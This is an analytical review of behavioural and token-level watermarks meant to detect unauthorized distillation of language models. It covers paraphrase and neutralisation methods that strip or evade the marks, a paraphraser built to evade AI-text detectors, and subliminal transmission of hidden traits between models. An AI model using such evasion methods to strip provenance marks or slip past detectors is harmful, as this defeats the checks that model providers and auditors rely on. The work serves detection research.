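The hidden-signal explanation draws on subliminal learning, in which a teacher passes on a trait through text that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) reported this effect in the *Nature* paper *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In the best-known example, a teacher with a preference for owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on the lists develops a stronger preference for owls. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student started from the same weights.

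A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose that the teacher acquired its trait through a small change d to those weights. On any input, the change shifts its output by about Jd, where J is a matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight. Now give a student the original weights and train it for one small step to match the teacher's output, using squared error as the loss. Its weights move by about ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

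dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

The right-hand side is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it cannot be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the direction of the teacher's change, or at right angles to it, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the student started from different weights, its outputs would respond through a different matrix and the square would disappear. There would be no general reason for its step to bring it closer to the trait. (A student trained through an API sees sampled text, not the teacher's exact outputs, so real training follows this calculation only loosely.)

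This channel can't explain the main results of Yang and colleagues, because their Gemma, OLMo and Qwen students did not start from the Llama teacher's weights. Even the Qwen teacher and student in their first experiment could not have shared starting weights, because they differed more than tenfold in size.

The closing questions are in the text, so any student capable of learning the pattern can pick it up without a hidden channel. Token-level watermarks also pass through the visible text, although a reader cannot see them. Yang and colleagues got the idea for their study from an experiment of this kind with models that write DNA sequences. They put a green-list watermark in a teacher of 500 million parameters and trained a student of 100 million on 2,000 of its sequences. The watermark was detectable in 95.5% of the student's sequences, at a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms. A signal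 can therefore be meaningless to a reader without depending on shared weights, provided it is a regularity in the tokens themselves.

Researchers could look for a hidden signal by deleting the closing question from every marked answer before training. If the student still asked more often than its controls, something else in the answers must have carried the habit. This might be a hidden signal or an ordinary clue, such as a change in how the teacher wrote its last paragraph. Comparing a student that shared the teacher's starting weights with one that did not would help separate the two explanations. Yang and colleagues have not tested such filtering.

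A company that distils Claude or GPT through an API normally has no access to the weights those models started from, so it is unlikely to inherit much through this channel. But if a provider builds its product on an open-weight model such as Llama, a distiller can use the same model as the student, and deleting the closing questions might not remove every trace of the provider's changes to the weights. If the provider created the habit with a system prompt alone, it made no such changes, and the calculation would apply only to the extent that the prompt affects the teacher's outputs as a small change of weights would.

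## What happens when the questions are reworded

A distiller might reword questions from a public data set before sending them to a provider, either to get more varied answers or to make its requests harder to recognise. Yang and colleagues tested whether the closing question survives this rewording. They reworded every user question with the program DIPPER, sent the new versions to the teacher under the same system prompts, and trained new students on the answers. The new students then answered the same 561 held-out prompts as the other students, in their original wording.

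This procedure rewords only the questions, not the teacher's answers. A distiller trying to remove a mark would reword the answers before training, as Chang and colleagues and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) do in their removal tests. Here the system prompt still contains the instruction to ask a question, and the teacher can still follow it. The experiment therefore mainly tests how well the habit holds up under unusual input, and gives little evidence about whether it would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

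### What DIPPER does to a question

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter language model, to reword AI-written text so that detectors miss it. They trained it on 6.3 million pairs of passages from different English translations of the same novels. Two settings, each from 0 to 100, control how many words it changes and how much it reorders the content. Yang and colleagues set both to 60, the strongest combination in Krishna and colleagues' main experiments. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025), which also used DIPPER to reword a model's inputs, set both to 40 and called this "moderate".

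DIPPER does not always preserve meaning at such high settings. Krishna and colleagues had three English teachers and editors compare 20 passages with versions reworded at a word setting of 60, without reordering. Only 70% of their ratings were "approximately equivalent" or "nearly equivalent". DIPPER sometimes left out content or changed unfamiliar names.

Those passages were prose, whereas many of Yang and colleagues' prompts were maths problems and programming tasks. Changing a word in a novel seldom matters much, but changing a number or variable name can turn a problem into a different one or make it nonsensical. Yang and colleagues don't report checking whether the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

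### Why the teacher complied less often

With the full question marker, the rewording cut the teacher's rate from 90.93% to 60.37%. Yang and colleagues call the share that remains the teacher's retention:

R_T = teacher's rate on reworded questions / teacher's rate on original questions = 60.37 / 90.93 = 66.4%

In the data for the 20% question marker, the rate fell from 17.85% to 11.93%, a retention of 66.8%. This result adds little independent evidence because the marked rows came from the same system prompt and a subset of the same reworded questions.

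It is odd that rewording a user's question should make a model ignore a separate instruction so often. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested the same Llama 3.3 model on 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. The model met the requirements in 92.1% of cases, in 89.6% when it also had to pass on a reworded version, and in 88.9% when it also had to pass on three. The comparison is loose because their test put the requirement in the user's message rather than in a separate instruction. But they also had an automatic checker look for faulty rewordings.

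*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), another study that checked its rewordings, got a similar result. It asked models to choose what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. One language model reworded the questions, and two others compared each new version with the original. Across four models, the rewording made no statistically reliable difference to how often they chose to protect the living thing first.

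Careful rewording can still change what a model does. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a question that a model answers correctly, and an equivalent version that makes it favour the wrong answer. But a loss of one third is much larger than the one Dong and colleagues found, so damaged questions seem a likely cause. If so, R_T reflects the effects of DIPPER at 60/60 more than it reflects closing questions. Yang and colleagues could check this by having people mark which reworded questions still make sense, then calculating R_T for those alone.

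Results from the control students hint that rewording the questions also changed the teacher's answers in ways other than compliance with the marked prompt. The judge found conditional advice in 25 of about 1,680 answers from Gemma controls trained on the original data, but in only 6 from those trained on the reworded data. The count fell from 25 to 9 for OLMo and from 30 to 28 for Qwen. The exact counts are unreliable because the judge misses a lot of advice.

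### How much the students kept

Student retention, R_S, is defined in the same way:

R_S = rate of students trained on reworded data / rate of students trained on original data

Dividing it by the teacher's retention gives R_rel, which compares the student's loss with the teacher's:

R_rel = R_S / R_T

If R_rel is 100%, the student's rate fell by the same proportion as the teacher's. A lower value means the student lost a larger share of the habit than the teacher did.

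| | Teacher | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full question marker** | | | | |
| Original questions | 90.93% | 80.87% | 73.56% | 41.08% |
| Reworded questions | 60.37% | 47.87% | 54.88% | 17.65% |
| Retention (R_T or R_S) | 66% | 59% | 75% | 43% |
| R_rel | – | 89% | 112% | 65% |
| **20% question marker** | | | | |
| Original questions | 17.85% | 15.52% | 31.99% | 15.98% |
| Reworded questions | 11.93% | 2.20% | 7.43% | 8.63% |
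| Retention (R_T or R_S) | 67% | 14% | 23% | 54% |
| R_rel | – | 21% | 35% | 81% |

With the full marker, the habit remained easy to detect in all three families. Even Qwen's rate of 17.65% was far above the 1.07% of its controls trained on reworded data. The 20% marker survived rewording much less well. Gemma students asked a closing question in only 2.20% of their answers, close to the 1.67% for Qwen students with no marker.

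R_rel is easier to interpret after rearranging it. If τ_S and τ_T are the student's and teacher's rates with the original questions, and τ_S′ and τ_T′ are their rates with the reworded ones, then

R_rel = (τ_S′ / τ_S) / (τ_T′ / τ_T) = (τ_S′ / τ_T′) / (τ_S / τ_T)

The last expression is relative transfer with reworded data divided by relative transfer with the original data. For OLMo and the full marker, relative transfer is 54.88 / 60.37 = 90.9% with the reworded data and 73.56 / 90.93 = 80.9% with the original data, and 90.9 / 80.9 gives 112%. OLMo therefore copied its teacher a little more completely with the reworded data. Its 90.9% is barely above the 88.9% that Gemma reached with the original questions.

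R_rel can therefore be high because the result on the original data was weak, or low because that result was inflated. OLMo's R_rel of 35% with the 20% marker looks poor partly because its relative transfer started at 179%. Rewording the questions reduced that to 62%, still more than three times Gemma's 18%.

### A ceiling that one family exceeded

With the full marker, OLMo kept 75% of its original rate when the questions were reworded, while the teacher kept 66%. Yang and colleagues treat this as a surprising case of a student preserving the watermark "above the teacher itself", although they also describe the teacher's retention as a "ceiling" that no distillation pipeline can recover beyond. OLMo exceeded the teacher only in the share retained, and its actual rate of 54.88% was still below the teacher's 60.37%.

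R_T need not be a strict limit, because the teacher's rate fell on reworded questions, whereas the students answered questions in their original wording. Suppose that DIPPER garbled a third of the training questions and the teacher asked its closing question only after the intelligible ones. A student could learn that pattern and ask nearly every time on the held-out prompts, which DIPPER had not reworded, so its retention would be close to 100%. A student that did not learn the pattern would instead ask at the teacher's lower average rate.

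Nobody has checked whether OLMo did anything like this. A partial test would be to check whether the teacher's unmarked answers in the published data cluster on visibly damaged questions.

### Variation between training runs

There were also large differences between students trained on identical data, which the averages don't show. The table gives each student's rate with the full marker and reworded questions, followed by R_rel in brackets. R_rel compares each student with the one trained on the original data with the same random seed.

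| Seed | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 34.22% (62%) | 55.00% (108%) | 8.73% (29%) |
| 1815 | 57.50% (107%) | 62.21% (127%) | 20.07% (86%) |
| 7026 | 51.87% (99%) | 47.42% (102%) | 24.15% (85%) |

Gemma's three students were all between 78% and 83% with the original questions, but ranged from 34% to 58% with reworded ones. With 561 answers, the standard error of a rate near 50% is only about two percentage points, so the wider spread can't be due to chance in the test itself and must come from differences between the students that the training runs produced.

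Much of the difference between Gemma and OLMo comes from one run, seed 42. Without it, Gemma's R_rel would be about 103%, and Gemma, like OLMo, would appear to preserve the watermark better than the teacher. All three of OLMo's values are above 100%, but they pair runs by seed across two data sets. Sharing a seed has no special meaning there, and a different pairing could put one value at 93%. Yang and colleagues give OLMo's R_rel as 112% with a standard deviation of 16 points. For an average of three runs, this implies a 95% interval of very roughly 70% to 150%, so the data are compatible with OLMo preserving the watermark no better than the teacher.

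All the students learned from a single set of rewordings, so we can't see how much the results would vary with another set. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) used DIPPER to reword the same texts several times and tested each version for a token-level watermark. The p-values varied about four times as much as when 30% of the tokens were replaced at random. Over 3,009 questions, much of this variation should average out in the teacher's overall rate. But a second pass through DIPPER would damage different questions, and we don't know how much that would affect a student as changeable as Gemma.

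### Why the 20% marker lost more

The teacher kept about two thirds of its closing questions in both data sets, so the extra loss of the 20% marker must have arisen in the students. These figures don't support Yang and colleagues' suggestion that this marker is more sensitive to changes in the prompts.

How Yang and colleagues sampled the students' answers may explain part of it. They used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p setting of 0.9. The top-p setting keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. The idealised student described earlier learns its teacher's average rate exactly and decides with a single token whether to ask.

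With the original questions, the student's chance of asking a question at this temperature is about 10.2%. Stopping has a probability of 89.8%, just below the 90% top-p cutoff, so asking remains possible and happens in about a tenth of the answers. With reworded questions, the learned probability of asking would be 11.93%, which the temperature lowers to 5.4%. Stopping then exceeds 90% by itself, so top-p removes the option of asking. A fall of one third in the teacher's rate would therefore remove the habit from the student's answers, even though the student had learned it perfectly.

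The full marker is in no such danger. A learned probability of 60.37% becomes about 65%, well clear of the cut-off.

In real students, the probability of asking varies between prompts, so some prompts will stay above the threshold. Still, the calculation fits Gemma and OLMo, which kept 59% and 75% of their original rates with the full marker but only 14% and 23% with the 20% marker. It doesn't fit Qwen, which kept more of the 20% marker than of the full one. Yang and colleagues could test the explanation without training more models, by sampling from the same students at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off. An auditor looking for a rare marker should also use those settings if the suspect model's API allows them.

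### A check on the overshoot hypothesis

Yang and colleagues attribute OLMo's overshoot with the 20% marker to its weight changes being too concentrated on the closing question. They add that this should make the habit harder to remove by rewording prompts, and they connect it with OLMo's R_rel of 112%.

But the two anomalies occur with different markers. OLMo overshot with the 20% marker, where it kept only 23% of its original rate, less than half of what Qwen kept without overshooting. The R_rel of 112% occurred with the full marker, where OLMo did not overshoot. Yang and colleagues suggest that R_rel can exceed 100% when a student learns a simple average instead of the teacher's hidden rule about which prompts to mark. The full marker has no hidden rule, since every prompt gets the same instruction.

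The hypothesis also predicts more overshooting at lower densities. Rewording reduced the density of the 20% data from 17.85% to 11.93%, so OLMo's relative transfer should have risen above 179%, but it fell to 62%. This is the only other low-density result available, and it counts against the hypothesis, though not conclusively, because the rewording changed the questions as well as the density.

No student in this experiment acquired the habit and then lost it, because the students trained on reworded data started from the base models. To find out whether OLMo's habit is unusually hard to remove, researchers would have to take the students that already overshoot, train them further on ordinary answers, and compare how quickly their questions disappear with how quickly Gemma's do.

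Yang and colleagues did not run the rewording test on the advisory marker, which they regard as a supplementary demonstration. They expect this marker to be the hardest of the three to remove, but without that test they have no experimental evidence that it survives even mild interference.

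## What happens when the answers are reworded

Yang and colleagues say they mark the conversation mainly because a distiller can weaken or remove a token-level watermark by having another model reword the teacher's answers before training. But they did not test their own markers against such rewording. They call this test the most pressing extension of their work and plan to run it on the full question marker once they have more computing time.

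For now, their claim of resistance rests on how the marker is built. Rewording an answer does not in itself remove a closing question, because the marker doesn't depend on word-choice statistics. In an appendix they go further, writing that behavioural and token-level watermarks have separate weaknesses "both by construction and in measured effect". But they tested their own markers only by rewording the questions, which can't show what would happen if another model reworded the teacher's answers.

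### Why the question might survive, and why it might not

Rewriters do not always keep the closing question, though a faithful paraphrase would. The program DIPPER, for example, can drop or reorder content. The marker has to be the last sentence, so a question that DIPPER moved up a paragraph would not count. A rewriter might also turn "How large are your files?" into "It would help to know how large your files are", which means nearly the same thing but would not count because the judge's instructions require a question mark.

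A bigger problem is that the distiller doesn't need a faithful paraphrase. The distiller wants the teacher's knowledge in a form suited to training, and the closing question adds almost nothing to that. A model told to keep only what answers the user's request might drop the question even if nobody knew it was a watermark. A single cut can remove the question and leave the rest of the answer complete, unlike a token-level pattern, which is hard to see but runs through the whole text.

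The number of questions a rewriter can drop before the habit disappears depends on the marker's density. If the rewriter keeps a fraction k of them, the student trains on data with density kρ instead of ρ. For the idealised student described earlier, Yang and colleagues' sampling settings remove the option of asking once the learned probability, here kρ, falls below about 17.7%. The smallest k that preserves the habit is therefore:

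Full question marker: k = 17.7 / 90.93 = 19%

20% question marker: k = 17.7 / 17.85 = 99%

The rewriter could drop four in five questions from the full marker before this hypothetical student stopped asking them, whereas dropping one in a hundred from the 20% marker would be enough to stop it. Real students have no such sharp threshold, but the 20% marker also lost more than the full marker in two of the three model families when the questions were reworded.

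Yang and colleagues recommend the 20% question marker for practical use, so a test of only the full marker would leave out the design that most needs testing.

### Which marker is most exposed

Yang and colleagues expect the three markers to differ sharply in how well they resist a distiller who knows what to look for. They consider the full question marker the most exposed, because it has an obvious form and a fixed place in nearly every answer. The 20% question marker has the same weakness in fewer answers. They expect the advisory marker to be the hardest to remove without damaging the answer.

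Their reason for the last prediction holds only if the answers include a restatement, and the advisory prompt has no instruction to include one. The ranking could still be right, because a sentence of conditional advice can appear anywhere in an answer and looks like the advice that models give unprompted. Finding it takes more judgement than checking the last sentence, and a distiller who deleted all such advice would lose some useful advice too.

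The order might be different for a distiller who doesn't know about the mark and has every answer reworded. A paraphraser is likely to replace "Worth noting" or "In practice, this works best when" with other phrases. If the judge relies on these stock phrases, it could miss an advisory marker whose meaning has survived. The judge could identify the closing question by its position and question mark as well as its wording.

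Secrecy therefore matters a good deal for the question markers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who knows the marker can try to suppress or filter it, and they don't present their method as ready for production.

### What rewording does to token-level watermarks

Experiments on token-level watermarks show how much of a mark can get through rewording into a student, and what the rewording costs the distiller. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 200,000 pairs of questions and answers from the chat model GLM-4-9B. The answers carried either a green-list watermark or SynthID-Text. They compared three attempts to get rid of the inherited mark:

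- **Plain paraphrasing:** DIPPER rewords every answer before training.
- **Targeted paraphrasing:** DIPPER does the same, but with a bias against the words that the watermark appears to favour.
- **Neutralisation:** the student trains on the original answers, and the distiller applies the bias to the student whenever it writes.

The table gives the median p-value for the largest sample of the student's text in each test. A small value is strong evidence of the watermark.

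| Watermark and tokens tested | Original answers | Plain paraphrasing | Targeted paraphrasing | Neutralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, the same everywhere (3,000) | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| Green list, set by one preceding token (30,000) | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| Green list, set by two preceding tokens (1 million) | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text, the same everywhere (3,000) | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
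| SynthID-Text, set by one preceding token (30,000) | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |

Plain paraphrasing removed the weaker watermarks but left clear evidence of the two strongest. Targeted paraphrasing left no sign of any of them.

Pan and colleagues conclude that neutralisation also eliminates the watermark. But for the green lists in the first two rows, the p-value kept falling as the sample grew. With the list that depends on one preceding token, it fell from 0.099 at 10,000 tokens to 0.034 at 20,000 and 0.012 at 30,000. A weak but real signal would produce this pattern, because the test statistic grows with the square root of the sample size. If the trend continued, the p-value would be about 0.00002 at 100,000 tokens. That is a fifteenth of the text that Sander and colleagues used for their text-only test, so an auditor could well detect the signal that remains after neutralisation.

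Paraphrasing also made the copied model worse. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers scored out of 10, the Llama student started at 2.64 and reached between 3.86 and 4.24 after training on the original answers. Training on DIPPER's paraphrases raised it only to between 2.90 and 3.40. Plain paraphrasing therefore removed between 44% and 84% of the improvement, depending on the watermark. With targeted paraphrasing, one student scored 2.01, worse than before training. Neutralisation kept nearly all of the improvement.

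A distiller with a better rewriter can avoid this loss. Chang and colleagues had a Qwen model reword the reasoning that their teacher wrote before each answer, with mild, moderate or aggressive instructions. They then discarded faulty rewrites and trained 20 students at each strength for each version of the watermark. These students solved over 77% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 68 to 69% for students trained on the original reasoning. Rewording did not lower the students' scores and may have raised them, perhaps because a Qwen student learns more easily from another Qwen model's prose.

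The next table shows the share of students that tests detected, at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. The three numbers in each cell are for watermarks that depend on one, two and three preceding tokens. (The first number covers only 15 students.)

| Rewording of the reasoning | Student's text only | Student's weights and original reasoning | Student's weights and reworded reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
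| None | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Mild | 100 / 100 / 90% | 93 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Moderate | 33 / 15 / 5% | 53 / 55 / 55% | 87 / 100 / 100% |
| Aggressive | 13 / 15 / 0% | 7 / 5 / 10% | 33 / 55 / 55% |

After mild rewording, the watermark could still be read from text alone, but detection of the three-token version fell from 85% to 25% at a threshold of one false alarm in a thousand. After moderate rewording, only the one-token version had a detection rate clearly above the false-alarm rate, at 5 of 15 students. The groups are too small to distinguish 15% from 5%.

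Chang and colleagues conclude that moderate rewording hides the watermark from the provider but leaves it in the student's weights. But the high detection rates in the last column require the reworded reasoning on which the student trained, and normally only the distiller has that. The interpretation is also doubtful, because the rates could show that the student memorised the reworded reasoning, not that the watermark survived in its weights. Chang and colleagues gave the same warning about memorised training text when they used this kind of test on students that had trained further on clean data.

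### What this implies for a visible habit

None of these figures can be used to estimate how often a closing question survives rewording. A thorough rewording could break up every marked combination of words and still keep the question, while a light edit could remove the question and leave most of those combinations in place.

A habit may have an advantage if it appears in text that isn't reworded. Chang and colleagues reworded only the reasoning and kept the final answer unchanged, so a question at the end of the teacher's answers would have survived all three strengths of rewording. A distiller who thinks the watermark is in the long reasoning, and wants to keep the answers exact, could miss such a habit.

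Pan and colleagues' targeted methods would also be poor at removing a habit. They work because a token-level watermark depends on only a few preceding tokens, whereas what the student learns about a subject depends on much more of the text. Averaging over many contexts that end with the same word therefore cancels out the knowledge and leaves the watermark's bias toward certain tokens. A habit such as ending with a question depends on the whole preceding answer, so this average would not isolate it. But a distiller who can see the closing question does not need this technique to remove it.

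The results also weaken the case against token-level watermarks. If these watermarks survive mild rewording, as they did in Chang and colleagues' test, a behavioural watermark has to survive stronger changes to be worth adding.

### Marks that already depend on meaning

Other researchers have tried to make watermarks survive paraphrasing by putting them in the meaning of sentences. SemStamp, for example, selects each new sentence so that its meaning falls in a region determined by the previous sentence. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *AliMark* that SemStamp detected 91% of watermarked texts before GPT-3.5 reworded them and 22% afterward, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

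They attribute this mainly to paraphrasers splitting and merging sentences. Most of the 500 GPT-3.5 paraphrases they examined had a different number of sentences from the original. Splitting one sentence changes the context of the next, so SemStamp checks the next sentence's meaning against the wrong region. Even without rewording, deleting a fifth of the sentences at random cut detection to around 50%.

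A closing question doesn't depend on the sentence before it in this way, so splitting a sentence elsewhere in the answer wouldn't affect it. But SemStamp gives a reason not to assume that a mark survives whenever the meaning does, because its detector also relied on the order and boundaries of sentences, which a paraphraser can change. The question marker similarly relies on being at the end of the answer. These figures are for the marked text itself, and a student trained on that text could lose more of the mark.

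### Traits that pass through a faithful paraphrase

In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from unrelated text. If phrasing can carry a preference, the student might also pick up the habit of asking questions after an editor has removed every question, which would help the provider.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A judge model discarded paraphrases that were not close in meaning to the original, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways. For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases by a teacher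 without that prompt.

| Animal | Increase over the comparison model, percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | < 0.001 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | < 0.001 |
| Owl | 3.6 | 0.131 |
| Elephant | 2.6 | 0.002 |
| Wolf | 2.1 | 0.026 |

The effect was large for two animals, small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The result for wolves would not pass the stricter 0.01 threshold usually used for five comparisons. The p-values reflect only variation between questions, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

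Students picked up their teacher's preference even when the paraphrased sentences contradicted it. A teacher that loved dolphins paraphrased sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", and its student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than the comparison model. For eagles, the difference was 12.8 points. A second judge found few errors of meaning in the paraphrases, and the researchers found that teachers with a preference had softened or reversed the criticism in well under 1% of them. However, no people checked the paraphrases independently, so small differences in meaning could remain.

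This doesn't show that traits survive paraphrasing by a different model, because the model that paraphrased the text also had the trait. A distiller would give the teacher's answers to a different model, which would replace the teacher's phrasing with its own. The experiment suggests that the student might then pick up hidden traits from the rewriter, if the student and rewriter started from the same weights, but it gives no reason to think that a trace of the original teacher would remain. A visible question is more likely than a hidden preference to survive another model's rewording, because a faithful rewriter has to reproduce the question.

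### When a restriction moves the trait

In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) tried to block hidden traits by banning the characters that carried them. They used system prompts to give Qwen and Llama models either a love of animals such as ravens or snails, or an emotion, and asked them to continue lists of numbers and other wordless strings. They looked for a character that the model used too often in a certain position, banned it there and had the model write again. In 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, the model then overused another character. This never happened in 24 runs with neutral prompts.

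When all digits were banned, some models wrote out the trait directly. One model repeatedly produced the word "Snail", and when that word was banned too, it wrote "snai".

The bans reduced what students learned. Kim and Choi measured how far preferences differed between students of a raven-loving Qwen teacher and students of a snail-loving one. With four features banned, 64% of the difference remained, and with fourteen banned, 26% remained. The teachers' text changed much less. Even with fourteen features banned, their character frequencies still differed by 81% of the original amount.

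The ban did not test paraphrasing, because the teacher still had the trait in its system prompt as it wrote and could express it in another way. When an editor removes a closing question from a finished answer, the teacher cannot put the question somewhere else.

The findings are more relevant to a distiller who asks the teacher not to end with a question. The hidden system prompt would still tell the teacher to find out about the user's project, so it might ask in the middle of the answer or invite the user to describe the project. A student could then learn a displaced version of the habit that the original rubric would not count, though an auditor who expected this could look for it. But this is an analogy from number lists to conversation. Kim and Choi also found that a blocked trait does not always reappear in another form. When they created the preference by fine-tuning instead of a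 prompt, the model favoured the first fragment of the animal's name, and after they banned that fragment they found no measurable sign of the preference elsewhere.

### The experiment that would settle it

The first step would need no training. Yang and colleagues already have 3,009 answers that the teacher wrote with the full question prompt. They could have an unrelated model reword these answers, then count how many still end with a question of the right kind. People could read a sample of the rest to see whether the rewriter had dropped the question, moved it or made it a statement. If only 2% of the questions remained, training students would be of little use, but if 95% remained, we would expect students to behave much as they did in the main experiment.

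The full experiment should include all three markers and three kinds of rewriter: one told to preserve everything, one told to edit for clarity and brevity but not told about the mark, and one told what the mark is. The prompts should keep their original wording, so that any loss comes from changes to the answers. Each rewriter should also process the teacher's ordinary answers, because it may add questions or advice of its own. A control student trained on these rewritten ordinary answers would show how much of the habit came from the rewriter.

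The analysis could separate two kinds of loss, as Yang and colleagues did for reworded questions. If k is again the fraction of marked answers that keep the marker, then

student retention = k × (relative transfer with reworded answers / relative transfer with original answers)

For reworded answers, the denominator of relative transfer should be the density after rewording. A low k would mean the rewriter had removed the habit from the data, while a low value in the brackets would mean the habit was still in the data but the student had not learned it as well. Three training runs per condition may be too few to measure the value in the brackets, given how much Gemma's students varied when the questions were reworded.

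The researchers would also have to measure how well the students perform the tasks the distiller cares about, because a watermark that disappears only when the rewriter has ruined the training data is still useful. The results with DIPPER and Qwen show how much this depends on the rewriter.

Finally, the teacher's answers should carry a token-level watermark as well as the behavioural one, a combination that Yang and colleagues leave to later work. The same rewording would then act on both marks. The results would favour the behavioural watermark if, at some level of rewording, the student still performed well and still asked its closing question, but tests no longer detected the token-level watermark.

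## When a detected habit is evidence of copying

In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, a student that ends 16% of its answers by asking about the user's project is clearly unusual, but it might not be unusual among the assistants people use every day. Each marked student in the experiments has a control that differs only in its training answers, so a large gap between the two must come from the marker. An auditor has no such control, because the suspect model's training data is undisclosed and the other models on the market come from companies that made their own decisions about style.

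In the audit Yang and colleagues describe, the auditor takes the marker from the provider's ledger of system prompts, queries the suspect model, and runs "a calibrated rate test on 561 samples". The provider can use the ledger to prove what it planted and when. But the ledger doesn't record how often unrelated assistants show the same habit, and Yang and colleagues calibrate the test only on their own controls.

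### Why the controls rarely ask

The controls ended at most 1.67% of their answers with the right kind of question, partly because they started as base models without an assistant's habits. Using base models is good experimental design, but it removes the habits that could cause a false alarm in a real audit.

The controls' rates were also low because the teacher gave them almost no examples to copy. Without the marker instruction, Llama 3.3 asked such a question in 0.20% of its answers and gave conditional advice in 1.20%. These rates may be lower than Llama's natural ones, because the ordinary system prompt told it to answer "directly and completely", which could discourage a follow-up question.

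The controls show how a base model behaves after training on answers from a teacher that rarely asks questions. A commercial model suspected of copying has had assistant training, possibly with human raters who preferred replies that ask questions. An audit therefore needs the rate at which instruction-tuned models ask questions without having been trained on marked answers. Measuring this would require no training, only sending the same 561 prompts to a few dozen public assistants and running the same judge on the replies.

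### What deployed assistants do

Users have complained about closing questions for some time. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, an editor compares ChatGPT to an over-eager intern and cites offers like "Want me to put all that information in a handy table?" According to a column reposted on longform.social, ChatGPT and "plenty of other popular AI chatbots" add "Would you like me to…" to practically every answer.

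OpenAI has since tried to reduce it. According to TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business*, an update to GPT-5.3 in mid-March 2026 targeted "teaser-style phrasing", including endings that begin "If you want…". GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default model in May, avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also list a 28 May style change aimed at long and bullet-heavy answers, but that entry doesn't mention closing questions.

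These users' impressions and company descriptions show that the rate changes, but they don't include a rate an auditor could test against. A baseline from February 2026 might have been wrong for the same product by June, so an auditor would have to measure the comparison models at about the same time as the suspect model and record their versions.

The marker has to ask about the user's situation, and most of the endings that annoy people don't. "Want me to put that in a table?" offers more work without asking about the user's circumstances, and "Let me know if you want a shorter version" isn't a question. A strict judge should reject both. An example in the longform.social column is harder to classify. ChatGPT offered to explain how the networking service Tailscale would fit in with the writer's Raspberry Pi, a small computer. A judge could reasonably accept this offer because it concerns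 the user's technical environment, which is one of the subjects the marker covers.

We don't know how Yang and colleagues' judge would treat ordinary assistants' closing offers. Their advisory rubric explicitly excludes generic closing remarks, but their question rubric does not. The people who checked the judge saw only answers from the study's own student models, and few of those answers are likely to have contained such offers. Before an audit, people would need to label a sample of ordinary assistants' closing offers and see how many the judge counts as the habit.

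The TechRadar editor could not stop the habit by turning off a setting for follow-up suggestions or with the instruction "Do not ask follow-up questions". It stopped after the instruction "You should never end a response by asking a question". This is one person's experience with one product, but it suggests that customers, including distillers, can suppress a closing question with a blunt enough request.

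### A test with 50 queries

Suppose an auditor sends a suspect 50 prompts and decides to call it a copy if at least five answers contain the marker. For a model that shows the marker with probability p on each randomly chosen prompt, the chance of a positive result is

P(5 or more) = 1 − Σ C(50, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 4

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 50. Qwen students trained on the 20% question marker had a rate of about 16%, which gives a 92% chance of detection. Their controls had a rate of 1.67%, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.15%. On these figures, 50 queries are enough for a good test, and a person could read all the answers in an afternoon.

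The calculation assumes that a model that did not copy would behave like the controls. The table changes this baseline and keeps the rule the same. The last column is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is how many times more likely a copy is to test positive than an unrelated model.

| Marker rate in unrelated models | False alarms | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67% (Qwen controls) | 0.15% | about 600 |
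| 3% | 1.7% | 55 |
| 5% | 10% | 9 |
| 10% | 57% | 1.6 |
| 16% | 92% | 1 |

If unrelated models show the habit in 16% of their answers, the test flags them as often as it flags copies, so a positive result is no evidence of copying. The test is already poor at 5%, which is about how often the Qwen control in Yang and colleagues' preliminary experiment ended an answer with a question mark, though that experiment's test counted any question.

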